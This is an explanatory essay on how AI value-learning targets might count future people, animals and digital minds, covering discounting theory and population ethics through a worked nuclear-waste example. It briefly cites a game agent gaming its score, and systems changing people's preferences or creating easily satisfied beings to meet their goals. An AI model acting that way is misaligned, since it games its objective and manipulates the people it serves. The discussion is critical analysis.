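# How value-learning targets should count sentient beings who do not yet exist

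## The question: who counts when an AI's choices decide who will exist

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers its goal from the preferences, judgements or welfare of some set of beings, instead of being given a goal written by its designers. In most proposals, those beings are some or all of the people alive now. Yet a system with enough influence also affects people, animals and possibly digital minds that come into existence later, and many of its choices help determine which of them will exist. Those later beings might count only because people alive now care about them, in their own right even before they exist, or in their own right only once they exist. Economists and philosophers debated versions of this question long before AI researchers encountered it.

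### Learned goals and their targets

Designers usually have a system learn its goal because people are bad at writing goals down. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes a "standard model" of AI in which designers fix an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that this fails outside the laboratory because designers can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) retells a small case in which an agent playing the racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly for points and never finished the race. Russell proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and takes human behaviour as its main evidence. In the formal version, an "assistance game", the robot's job is to maximise a payoff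 function that the human knows and it does not. The robot begins with a probability distribution over possible payoff functions and revises it as the two interact.

The target of such a system is what its designers intend it to promote once the learning succeeds. Choosing a target remains a problem even if the learning works perfectly. Gabriel distinguishes six candidates: a person's instructions, the person's intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests or well-being, and values, by which he means what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. When many people are involved, a common approach is to maximise the satisfaction of those people's aggregate preferences, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes in order to criticise. Existing systems also tend to target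 preferences; *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that they often give users what their clicks suggest they want.

Preference, volition and welfare can differ even for one person. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates the difference between preference and volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His stated preference is for box A, while his volition, meaning what he would want with better information and more reflection, is for box B. Welfare is what is good for Fred, whatever he wants. If owning the diamond would only get him robbed, he is better off with neither box, even if he would take the diamond knowing the risk.

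Preferences also adjust to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may come to accept it and ask for less. A system that shapes the world later people grow up in therefore shapes what they will ask for. If it counts only their preferences, it may treat their low expectations as contentment.

### Why beings who do not yet exist are a special case

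In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that any target that draws on a group's views requires three decisions: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the process itself, because it gives no answers until someone has set it up. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere first came about because men voted for it.

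The first problem with future beings is measurement, because nobody can survey them, watch what they do or scan their brains. Designers have to rely on a proxy, an available being who describes what the absent one would want, and they have to decide who serves as proxy and how to question them. Living people give inconsistent answers about the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present against future gains and losses, in which the measured discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which values the future above the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value at all. Some of the spread reflects differences in what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the procedure. A system that asks living people how much they care about later generations may therefore get an answer that depends largely on how it asked.

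The other difficulty is that a powerful system's own actions change how many beings there will be, of what kinds, and with what wants. An ordinary opinion poll doesn't have this problem, because the population stays the same while the pollster works. Russell worries about systems that have an incentive to change living people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A system can also bring about new beings who are easy to satisfy, without changing anyone's preferences.

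Even a target restricted to the living is open to this sort of interference, because births and deaths change who is alive. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines a person who kills everyone holding a rival ethical view. A system that follows the aggregate values of everyone currently alive would then treat the killer's view as society's and act on it. Baum mentions fertility policy as a slower way to achieve the same result.

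This question matters more when an AI system has wider influence. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) treats choosing one target for all systems, or for a single all-powerful one, as choosing what will probably become humanity's future. Most of the beings in that future may not exist yet, since the Earth should stay habitable for something like a few billion years.

### Four ways to count them

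A being has standing when its views or interests enter the target in their own right. The target counts beings with standing directly, and counts others indirectly, only as far as those with standing care about their interests. Designers have four main options for counting future beings.

1. Through the living. Only beings alive now have standing, and later ones matter to the extent that the living want them to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes as what currently existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought faster, belongs here.
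2. As expected members. The system includes the beings it expects to exist after its action, and weighs their predicted volitions alongside those of the living.
3. As members once they exist. At each moment the system acts on the volitions of the beings then alive, and it adds newcomers as they arrive.
4. Under a fixed welfare function. Designers decide in advance whose welfare counts and how to add it up, and the system promotes the result whatever anyone thinks of it. Baum's example is a system that maximises the welfare of all sentient beings.

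These options differ in whether future beings have a say in setting the target or only have their welfare taken into account. The word "standing" can obscure this difference. Baum defines it as having one's ethical views included in the process. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, quotes that definition and inserts "or morally relevant interests" in brackets, which extends standing to beings whose welfare counts but who have no views to contribute. The law, for example, protects small children even though they cannot vote. Baum thinks leaving children out of the process may do little damage as long as their parents are included, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. He is less hopeful about distant generations, who have no one similarly invested in them.

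Under a fixed welfare function, future beings count from the beginning, but only the designers who picked the function ever get a say. Beings who become members once they exist get a say only in decisions that are still open by then. Expected members get a say before they exist, but only through the system's forecast of what they will want, and the same system influences who they turn out to be.

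The case for counting future beings only through the concern of living people rests mostly on legitimacy. Programmers have no special right to impose their morality on everyone else, so they should leave the decision to the people it affects, and only living people are available to make it. Moret replies on behalf of animals and digital minds. He imagines a target that follows the volition of one person, the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the system. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as the chief executive cared about them after long reflection. Few people would accept this arrangement just because the chief executive might care a great deal, and Moret sees no better reason for those outside humanity to accept a similar arrangement from humans. His reply applies fairly well to future people who are certain to exist. It is weaker for beings whose existence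 is still undecided, because until the system acts there is no definite group whom the arrangement leaves out.

### A cheap store for nuclear waste

*Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management* (1983) describes the disposal of radioactive waste as "a paradigm of an intergenerational moral problem", and the example is useful for comparing the four options. Suppose a system must choose between a sound store and a cheap one. The cheap store leaves the people now living 100 units of welfare better off in total. It holds for 200 years and then leaks, and each of the 1,000 people living nearby by then loses one unit. For simplicity, assume that one scale measures both welfare and the satisfaction of volitions. The people now living know all of this, and they give a loss to someone two centuries away one-twentieth the weight of a loss of their own.

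If future people count only through the concern of the living, the leak's 1,000 units of harm are divided by 20 and count as 50. The saving is 100, so the system builds the cheap store. It would build the sound one only if the living cared more than twice as much, so that later losses had over a tenth of the weight of their own. More information would not change how much they care, because they already know about the leak. Longer reflection might raise or lower their concern. Gabriel grants that alignment with present people can produce some concern for future people, but he expects that concern to weaken for people further in the future. A leak after 2,000 years could then count for far less, even if it did just as much harm. Because he expects this weakening, Gabriel would rather ground the concern in the value future people have themselves.

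If the later people count as expected members, their 1,000 units get full weight and the system rejects the cheap store. This result has two weaknesses. First, it depends on how far ahead the set reaches. If the set includes only beings who exist shortly after the decision, it leaves out the victims of the leak, and the system chooses the cheap store again. Second, the system's choice can enlarge the set. Suppose the sound store leads to a population of 1,000 people in 200 years with 10 units each, while the cheap one, through cheaper energy, leads to 1,200 people with 9 units each. The cheap store then comes out ahead by 10,800 to 10,000, even though everyone near it is worse off than the people near the sound store would have been. Moret rejects this way of counting because of a far more extreme version, in which the system creates enormous numbers of digital minds with wishes that are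 trivial to satisfy.

Suppose instead that future people count only once they exist. None of them exist on the day of the decision, so the sum is again 50 against 100, and the cheap store goes ahead. By year 190, the people living near the store do count, and they have a strong interest in the waste staying where it is. If the system can drain and reseal the store for 30 units, it does so, and the later population loses 30 instead of 1,000. Moret relies on this kind of correction for much larger harms, arguing that once the potential victims of some vast suffering exist, the system would almost certainly prevent it. But the correction protects the people near the waste store only if repair is still possible in year 190.

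With a fixed welfare function, the answer depends on which function the designers chose. Under a plain sum over everyone who ever lives, the cheap store is the worse choice, because the 1,000 units of welfare at stake in 200 years outweigh the 100 at stake today. A function that discounts later welfare can favour the cheap store. At any rate above about 1.2 per cent a year, 1,000 units in 200 years count for less than 100 today, and at 5 per cent they count for about 0.06. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such discounting indefensible. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that with a 5 per cent rate, a billion people dying five centuries from now would matter less than a single death next year.

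### Victims who owe their existence to the choice

So far the example has mostly treated the people near the store as if the decision affected them but not whether they would exist. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* distinguishes two cases. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. The same people would have lived whether or not he checked, so he has made things worse for them in an ordinary sense. In the second, a community picks a risky energy policy that raises its standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster. A change on that scale affects who marries whom and when they conceive children. After 200 years, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy.

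If the victims' lives are still worth living, the risky policy is not worse for any of them. Parfit named this puzzle the non-identity problem. He was inclined to think the objection to the policy is as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. Others hold that what is bad must be bad for someone, so they see no objection to the policy.

The waste store could be either kind of case. If the system is only choosing between two tanks at one site, the same people may well exist later either way. If the savings spread through the whole economy, the choice will change who exists. Moret expects that almost everything a superintelligent system might do would change the number and kinds of beings that exist afterwards.

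The effect of the choice on who will exist matters least if future people join the target once they exist. Whoever lives near the store in year 190 will want to avoid the radiation, whether or not they owe their lives to the decision that put it there. If future people count through the living, the result depends on what the living care about. Concern for whoever turns out to live in the valley still applies when the choice changes who that is. But if the living care only about not making anyone worse off than that person would otherwise have been, even a weight of one-twentieth falls to zero. Similarly, a fixed welfare function that compares totals still includes the loss of 1,000 units, while one that includes only losses to particular people counts no loss and allows the cheap store even without discounting.

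Expected members raise a deeper problem, because the choice of store determines which people there will be to consult. If the system builds the cheap store, the people who live near it may be glad, on balance, that it did, because otherwise they would never have lived. The people who would have lived near the sound store are not among those consulted.

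## Adding up welfare across generations, from 1928

A system has to weigh the welfare of future people against that of people alive now, even if it can predict exactly who will live later. Economists have mostly studied this problem by assuming that no one's choices change the number of people at each date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* notes that Parfit later called such cases "Same Numbers Choices".

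### Ramsey's refusal to discount

The modern debate begins with the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. Saving takes enjoyment from people now and gives it to people later, so the answer depends on how much weight later enjoyment gets. Ramsey gave later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment. He wrote that discounting it is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

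Ramsey also assumed that the community lasts forever, which creates a technical problem because its total enjoyment is infinite under many different plans. To avoid this, he assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it over all time. On the best plan, the amount saved, multiplied by the enjoyment from one more pound of spending, equals the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. John Maynard Keynes gave him a simple explanation. If a community that saves £300 a year saves one pound less, it reaches every later stage 1/300 of a year late. It therefore loses 1/300 of a year's gap between Bliss and its present enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, this loss equals the enjoyment from spending the extra pound.

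Ramsey tried the rule on a family with £500 a year. On his illustrative scale, Bliss is 8 units, spending £200 a year gives 3 units, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Saving £300 satisfies the rule, since 300/60 and 8 − 3 are both 5. The family should therefore save three-fifths of its income, which Ramsey admitted is far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Pure time discounting gives welfare less weight solely because it comes later. At a rate of *r* a year, a unit of welfare *t* years away has a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 500 years, the weight is about 0.61 with a rate of 0.1 per cent, 0.007 with 1 per cent, and 0.0000004 with 3 per cent. Over ten years the same rates give 0.99, 0.91 and 0.74, so people who choose a rate by thinking about their own lives can easily miss how much the results differ over centuries.

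*Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) uses a standard formula to separate discounting money from discounting welfare. The discount rate on consumption is ρ + θ*g*, where ρ is the rate of pure time discounting, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. With growth of 2 per cent and θ at 1.5, the rate on consumption is 3 per cent even if ρ is zero. Later people's welfare then counts in full, but an extra pound does less for them because they are richer. If climate damage made them poorer than people today, *g* would be negative, and an extra pound for them could count for more than a pound now.

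Later in his paper, Ramsey allowed pure time discounting, but only at a constant rate, such as one that halves the weight of welfare each century. He explained that if the rate varied with distance from the present, generations could disagree about the same plan even though they discounted in the same way. If people in 1928 discounted the next fifty years steeply and later years gently, they would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the gentle rate, while people alive in 2000 would compare them at the steep rate. Real people do seem to discount like this. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky, 1997) reports experiments in which the rate falls as the period in question gets further away. A system that copied this pattern from living people and restarted it each year would keep abandoning its long-term plans. A group whose members discount at different constant rates can run into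 the same problem.

### Moments or lifetimes

There are two ways to total up welfare over time, and discussions of future people often slide between them. Ramsey took the community's enjoyment at each moment and added up the moments:

$$\int \Big(\sum_{i \text{ alive at } t} w_i(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where *w_i*(*t*) is how well person *i*'s life is going at time *t*. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead give each person a single number for their whole life history, including its length and circumstances, and add up the people:

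$$\sum_i L_i$$

where *L_i* is person *i*'s lifetime welfare.

In one case, a person lives for 80 years. In another, two people live for 40 years each, the second born when the first dies. Everyone has one unit of welfare a year. If lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare at each moment of a life, and there is no discounting, both methods give 80 units in both cases. If either condition changes, the two methods give different results.

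| Method | One life of 80 years | Two successive lives of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moments, no discounting | 80 | 80 |
| Lifetimes, no discounting | 80 | 80 |
| Moments, 2 per cent discount | 40 | 40 |
| Lifetimes, 2 per cent discount from date of birth | 80 | 58 |
| Lifetimes, no discounting, at most 60 units per life | 60 | 80 |

The fourth row discounts lives by date of birth, as Chichilnisky and colleagues describe. At 2 per cent a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that begins today. The second short life in the table begins 40 years later, so all of its welfare is discounted. In the long life, the same later years keep their full weight because the person was born earlier. The final row caps what any one life can contribute. The cap of 60 is arbitrary, but any cap makes the two methods give different results once lives are long enough,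 which might matter for digital minds that run for thousands of years.

The moment-by-moment total gives a system no reason to keep a particular person alive. If someone dies at 40 and an equally happy newcomer immediately takes their place, the total does not change. A measure based on lifetime welfare can count this replacement as a loss, because the value of a life may depend on how its parts fit together. A person who dies halfway through a project has lost something that the newcomer's good years do not restore to them. A target that counts beings only once they exist works from whoever is alive at each moment, so it fits the moment-by-moment total more naturally.

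### Why endless generations resist equal weights

Suppose now that there are infinitely many generations, and that each has a welfare level between 0 and 1. A stream is the whole list of these levels, starting with the present generation. Two conditions on a ranking of streams look hard to give up:

- Equal treatment: if two generations swap welfare levels, the stream is exactly as good as before.
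- Sensitivity: if one generation does better and none does worse, the stream is better.

The obvious methods, summing and averaging, fail when there are infinitely many generations. The sum is infinite whether every generation gets 1 or every generation gets one-half, so it does not distinguish the two cases. An average gives each of *N* generations a weight of 1/*N*, and as Chichilnisky points out, this weight falls to zero as *N* grows without limit.

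In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that the problem does not come only from the choice of method. While trying to define impatience precisely for a consumer with an endless programme of consumption, he found that a sensitive ranking that also satisfies a slightly strengthened continuity condition must favour earlier satisfaction in at least some comparisons. Continuity means, roughly, that nearly identical streams get nearly identical rankings. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, later applied the result to successive generations and thought it a crushing answer to anyone who wanted to weight them equally. Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that Koopmans meant it to apply so widely.

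A simple case shows how the conflict arises. Let the first generation have a welfare of 0 and every later one a welfare of 1. Equal treatment implies that the stream is just as good if the generation with 0 is instead the thousandth, or the millionth. Suppose continuity is defined so that a change matters less the further away it is. As the generation with 0 moves further off, the stream gets closer to one in which everybody has 1, so the original stream must be exactly as good as that one. This violates sensitivity, because the first generation is worse off in the original stream.

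This version of continuity arguably already favours the present, since it makes distant changes matter less. In 1965 Peter Diamond used a weaker version, under which two streams are close only if no generation, however distant, fares very differently in them. He proved that no complete ranking can combine even this weaker continuity with equal treatment and sensitivity.

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity altogether. They asked only that the ranking give each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams, and they still found a contradiction. A counting argument proves it:

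1. Pair each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction has a generation. For any cut-off *r* between 0 and 1, consider the stream in which generations with fractions below *r* have a welfare of 1 and the others have 0.
2. Raise one of the others from 0 to 1. Sensitivity requires a higher score, so each cut-off has its own gap on the number line, running from the old score to the new one.
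3. Take a higher cut-off *s*. Its stream gives a welfare of 1 to everyone who had it under *r*, and to infinitely many more. Equal treatment lets the extra 1 from step 2 change places until it belongs to one of these additional generations. Sensitivity then puts the score for *s* above the whole gap for *r*.
4. So no two gaps overlap. But each gap contains a fraction of its own, and there are more cut-offs than there are fractions. The gaps cannot all fit.

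No scoring rule can treat all generations equally and also respond to each one's welfare if it must cover an unrestricted set of endless futures. This matters for an AI system that picks the action with the highest expected score, because it needs a number for each outcome.

A ranking that leaves some pairs of streams unranked can have both properties. The "overtaking" rule, for example, ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. If one stream goes 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the lead changes with every generation and the rule does not rank them. Chichilnisky rejects both overtaking and Ramsey's method because they leave too many reasonable choices undecided.

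### No dictatorship of the present or the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, instead weakened equal treatment. She asked for a complete, sensitive ranking of welfare streams that is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. Under a dictatorship of the present, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is some date after which no change in welfare can reverse the result. Under a dictatorship of the future, changes to the welfare of any finite number of early generations can never reverse a result.

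Every discounted sum of welfare is a "dictatorship of the present", meaning that whenever it ranks one plan above another, there is a date after which no change to welfare can reverse the ranking. Suppose that society's welfare in each year lies between 0 and 1, and that one plan's discounted total is 1 higher than another's. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, no change to welfare from year 144 onwards can reverse the ranking, even if everyone from then on suffers under the first plan and flourishes under the second, because all those years together carry too little weight. At 0.1 per cent, the date moves to about year 7,600. A long-run average has the opposite fault, since it stays the same even if the first million generations live in misery.

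Chichilnisky solved the problem by adding a discounted sum to a term for how things go in the very long run. The sum reflects the present and the long-run term reflects the endless future, so neither the present nor the future alone determines the ranking. Under some regularity conditions, every ranking that satisfies the axioms has roughly this form.

The axioms protect later people less than their name suggests. When the cheap nuclear waste store leaks in 200 years, the welfare of the people near it falls. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the discounted part of the score gives their loss a weight of about 0.003. The long-run part gives it no weight, because one generation's loss does not change an average over infinitely many generations. Ruling out both dictatorships therefore protects an infinite tail of generations but does little for any particular generation in it. The objection that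 discounting neglects identifiable victims in a given century still stands.

### A small chance of extinction

Peter Hammond's reply to Koopmans and Arrow, which he set out with Chichilnisky and Nicholas Stern, is that the endless future in these theorems is the wrong thing to rank. Humanity will die out at some unknown date. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore add up everyone's lifetime welfare without any pure time discounting, and take the expected value of the total:

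$$\sum_t \pi_t \sum_{i \in G_t} u_i$$

Here π_*t* is the chance that humanity survives to date *t*, *G_t* is the set of people who would be born then, and *u_i* is person *i*'s lifetime welfare. Never existing counts as zero. They prove that the total is finite and well defined under two assumptions:

1. The expected number of people who will ever live is finite.
2. Each person's lifetime welfare lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.

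With 100 million births a year and a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the expected number of future births is about 100 billion. If the amount each life can contribute, good or bad, is capped, the expected total cannot exceed 100 billion times the cap. The theorems do not apply to this method because they cover every possible endless stream, while the method covers only prospects with a finite expected population.

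The first assumption holds only if survival becomes unlikely faster than the population grows, so eventual extinction is not enough. If births rose by 1 per cent a year and the annual risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent, humanity would certainly die out eventually, but the expected number of births would be infinite. The assumption would also fail if there were a fixed chance that humanity never died out and births continued. For that case the paper suggests adding a long-run term like Chichilnisky's, weighted by the probability that humanity lasts for ever.

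At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, people born in 500 years have a weight of about 0.61, the same as under pure time discounting at 0.1 per cent. The method is formally a dictatorship of the present. Chichilnisky and colleagues accept the resemblance but find it much less troubling here, because the lower weight reflects the chance that these people will never live, and their welfare counts as much as anyone's if they do.

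### Uncertainty and pure time discounting

The two kinds of discounting respond differently to new information. If a system became certain that people would live near the waste store in year 200, it would no longer have reason to discount their welfare for uncertainty about their existence, but a pure time discount would stay the same. Living people's answers often mix the two. Someone who gives little weight to the year 2500 may care less about the people alive then, or may doubt that there will be any. A system that learned an overall discount rate from such answers and then added its own forecast of extinction could count the same doubt twice. If the learned rate and the forecast risk were each 0.1 per cent a year, the weight of welfare 500 years away would fall from 0.61 to about 0.37.

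*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) reports that most philosophers reject discounting well-being simply because it lies in the future, although some accept a small rate. The main argument against it is that someone's date of birth is no better a reason to ignore their suffering than their place of birth. People are impatient about their own lives, but someone who puts off a visit to the dentist suffers the consequences themselves, whereas a generation that puts off repairs to a waste store leaves the consequences to others.

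Ramsey himself seems to have been drawn to discounting the future. In a talk to a private society in Cambridge, he remarked that the eventual death of everything in the universe was so far off that its present value was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and choosing a rate for public decisions in the paper. A value learner that observes people's behaviour gets evidence mostly about their personal rates.

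Arrow gave two arguments for pure time discounting. The one he called strong is the logical conflict that Koopmans found, which a finite expected population removes. The weak one is that equal weights would require too much sacrifice from people now. Suppose that giving up one unit today yields 0.05 units every year for ever. Without discounting, the gain is infinite, so the present generation should keep giving things up until it has almost nothing. A small risk of extinction makes the gain finite but still large. At 0.1 per cent a year, each unit given up yields about 50 expected units. At low levels of risk, extinction discounting therefore does little to reduce the sacrifice, though Chichilnisky and colleagues hope it might answer the weak argument too.

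Still, the weak argument seems to concern how much one generation has to sacrifice, not how much later welfare is worth. A limit on sacrifice would address that concern directly, and would do so better than pure time discounting, which would also lead a system to ignore distant harms, such as the leak from the waste store, even when preventing them would require little sacrifice.

Schmidt and Barrett mention two further arguments, both for a small discount rate. The first is that people may have stronger duties to those close to them, as parents do to their children. This might justify some discounting by a system that acts on behalf of people now alive, but it is hard to see why it would apply to a system meant to be impartial between generations. The second is that the correct rate is uncertain. If zero and 3 per cent are equally likely to be right, welfare 500 years away has an average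 weight of about one-half, which corresponds to a constant rate of only 0.14 per cent. The low rate dominates the average over long periods, so this argument cannot support rates that give people in the distant future almost no weight.

The risk of extinction also makes it harder to defend the assumption that the number of people is fixed. If a system cut the annual risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, expected future births in the earlier example would rise from 100 billion to 200 billion. With an undiscounted total, the system would get credit for all the welfare in those extra lives. Whether it should get that credit depends on whether it is good to create happy people who would otherwise never have existed, which cannot be settled by choosing a discount rate.

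## Comparing populations of different people and sizes, from 1967

A target that gives a system credit for every happy life made possible by a lower risk of extinction treats creating happy people as good in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this idea in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), an early work in what became population ethics. Much of the work in the field since then has been a search for a population axiology, which is a ranking of outcomes that may differ in who exists and how many people exist. Nobody has found one that avoids every conclusion most people find unacceptable, and philosophers have proved that several attractive sets of requirements are each internally inconsistent.

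### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson held that moral duties concern the people who do or will exist. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody misses out, because the child never exists. The happiness the child would have had therefore gives the couple no duty to have the child. In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), he argued that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people.

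Narveson thought that a couple have no duty to conceive a child who would be happy, but that they do have a duty not to conceive one they know would spend a short life in constant pain, since that child would exist and have something to complain about. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the asymmetry. Most people find both judgements plausible, but it is hard to explain why they belong together. Narveson counts the miserable child's complaint but not the happy child's gladness, even though either child would exist if conceived.

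Risk makes the problem worse, because every birth carries some chance of misery. Suppose a child has a 99 per cent chance of a life worth 80 units of welfare and a 1 per cent chance of a life worth −50. If only the possible misery counts, the expected value of having the child is −0.5, and the asymmetry by itself counts against every birth in the same way. A defender can reply that good prospects cancel out bad ones but never give a reason to create somebody. That gives a sensible answer for the couple, but the defender has then conceded that the happiness of possible people has some weight.

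### Same numbers, different people

Parfit's non-identity problem is a difficulty for any view that relies on complaints. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a health service that can afford only one of two screening programmes. Both aim to prevent the same disability, which leaves life well worth living. In one, doctors test pregnant women for a rare condition and treat it, which saves 1,000 children a year from the disability. In the other, doctors test women who are planning to conceive and advise those with a temporary illness to wait two months. This also leads to 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births with the disability, but the children are different because they are conceived later.

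Cancelling the treatment programme makes 1,000 particular children worse off, whereas cancelling the advice to wait makes nobody worse off, because the disabled children would otherwise never have lived. Parfit still judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse.

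Under this principle, it is wrong to choose a leaking waste store that lowers welfare in the valley, even if the choice changes who lives there. But the principle applies only when both choices lead to the same number of people, so it does not cover the version in which the cheap store leads to a larger population than the sound one. Parfit looked for a wider principle, which he called Theory X, and admitted that he had not found it.

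### Why neutrality about new lives is unstable

People who see no duty to create happy people tend to think that an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse, at least if the life is neither wonderful nor dreadful. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this the intuition of neutrality in a paper in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 2* (2020). In *Weighing Lives* (2004), the philosopher John Broome argued that the intuition is much harder to maintain than it looks.

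Suppose, for example, that a parent has a welfare of 10 and that adding a child with a welfare between 1 and 9 is neutral. One natural reading of "neutral" is that the world with the child is exactly as good as the world without. On that reading, a world with the child at 2 and a world with the same child at 8 are both exactly as good as the childless world, so they are exactly as good as each other. But the child is much better off in the second world, and the parent is no worse off.

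Neutrality therefore has to mean something looser, such as that the worlds with and without the child are incomparable. Neither is better, and they are not equally good either. Now compare these outcomes:

| Outcome | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| No child | 10 | none |
| Child, no sacrifice | 10 | 2 |
| Child, with sacrifice | 9 | 8 |

The last outcome is better than the middle one, because the child gains 6 units and the parent loses only 1. If having no child were better than the last outcome, it would also be better than the middle one, so adding a child at 2 would make things worse, contrary to neutrality. The last outcome therefore cannot be worse than having no child. Yet it differs from having no child only by a loss to the parent, which is bad, and a birth that is supposed to be neutral, so the birth has somehow cancelled the loss.

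Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". On a larger scale, a policy that harmed everyone now alive might not count as worse than leaving them alone if it also created enough new people with fairly good lives. A target with this feature would do very little to protect living people from a system that needed few resources to create new people.

Broome concluded that there is a single neutral level of welfare, though its exact position may be vague. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse.

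### Total, average and critical-level views

For a population of *n* people with lifetime welfare levels *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the three best-known views score it as follows:

$$\text{Total}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \qquad \text{Average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \qquad \text{Critical level}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-c)$$

Here *c* is the critical level, the welfare a life must exceed before adding it improves the world. On all three views, zero is the welfare of a life that contains nothing good or bad for the person living it. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) also examines a compromise by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which multiplies average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹, where *k* is between zero and one. Each extra person adds less to the multiplier than the one before, so the result resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large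 ones.

The following table compares 10 excellent lives with 1,000 lives that are barely worth living.

| View | 10 lives at 10 | 1,000 lives at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Average | 10 | 0.2 |
| Critical level, *c* = 1 | 90 | −800 |
| Ng's compromise, *k* = 0.9 | 65 | 2 |

Only the total view ranks the larger population higher, and it does so however good the lives in the smaller population are, as long as the larger one is large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

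*Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2017) gives a less extreme case. One future has ten billion people in each generation, whose short lives contain only slightly more good than hardship. The other has one billion in each generation, who live about as well as the most fortunate people do today. If both last equally long, then on the total view the larger future is better whenever its lives contain more than a tenth as much welfare as those in the smaller one.

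The total view is also very sensitive to where zero welfare is set. If the number of people is fixed, subtracting the same amount from everyone's welfare never changes which outcome has the higher total. In the table, though, the populations differ in size, and subtracting 0.11 from every life gives 98.9 for the small population and 90 for the large one, which reverses the result. A system whose welfare estimates were almost perfect apart from this error in the zero would choose the wrong population by its own standard. Moving the zero has the same effect as adopting a critical level, so a designer who sets the scale also decides, perhaps without noticing, how good a life must be before it is worth adding.

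In the nuclear waste example, the total view favours the cheap store, with 1,200 people at welfare level 9, and the average view favours the sound one, with 1,000 people at welfare level 10. The critical-level view favours the cheap store if *c* is below 4 and the sound one if *c* is above 4.

### When misery ranks above happiness

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it has a worse problem when lives are bad. Parfit imagined a hell in which everyone suffers terribly and any children they had would suffer slightly less. If ten people with a welfare of −10 have ten children at −9, the average rises to −9.5, so the view counts the births as an improvement. The view also makes the value of a new life depend on the welfare of everyone else who has ever lived, so, as Parfit pointed out, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians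 lived.

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the critical-level view, which handles Parfit's hell correctly because every extra life below the critical level lowers the score. But some lives below that level are good for the people who live them. At a critical level of 1, adding 100 people at 0.5 changes the score by 100 × (0.5 − 1), or −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by −11. The view therefore ranks creating one person in torment above creating 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion.

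However bad the lives in one population are, a large enough population of people with positive welfare below the critical level scores lower. With a critical level of 1, a million people at −10 score −11 million, and any population of more than 22 million people at 0.5 scores lower. Raising the critical level gives stronger protection against the repugnant conclusion, but more lives that are reasonably good then fall below it. Setting it at zero avoids the sadistic conclusion but gives the total view.

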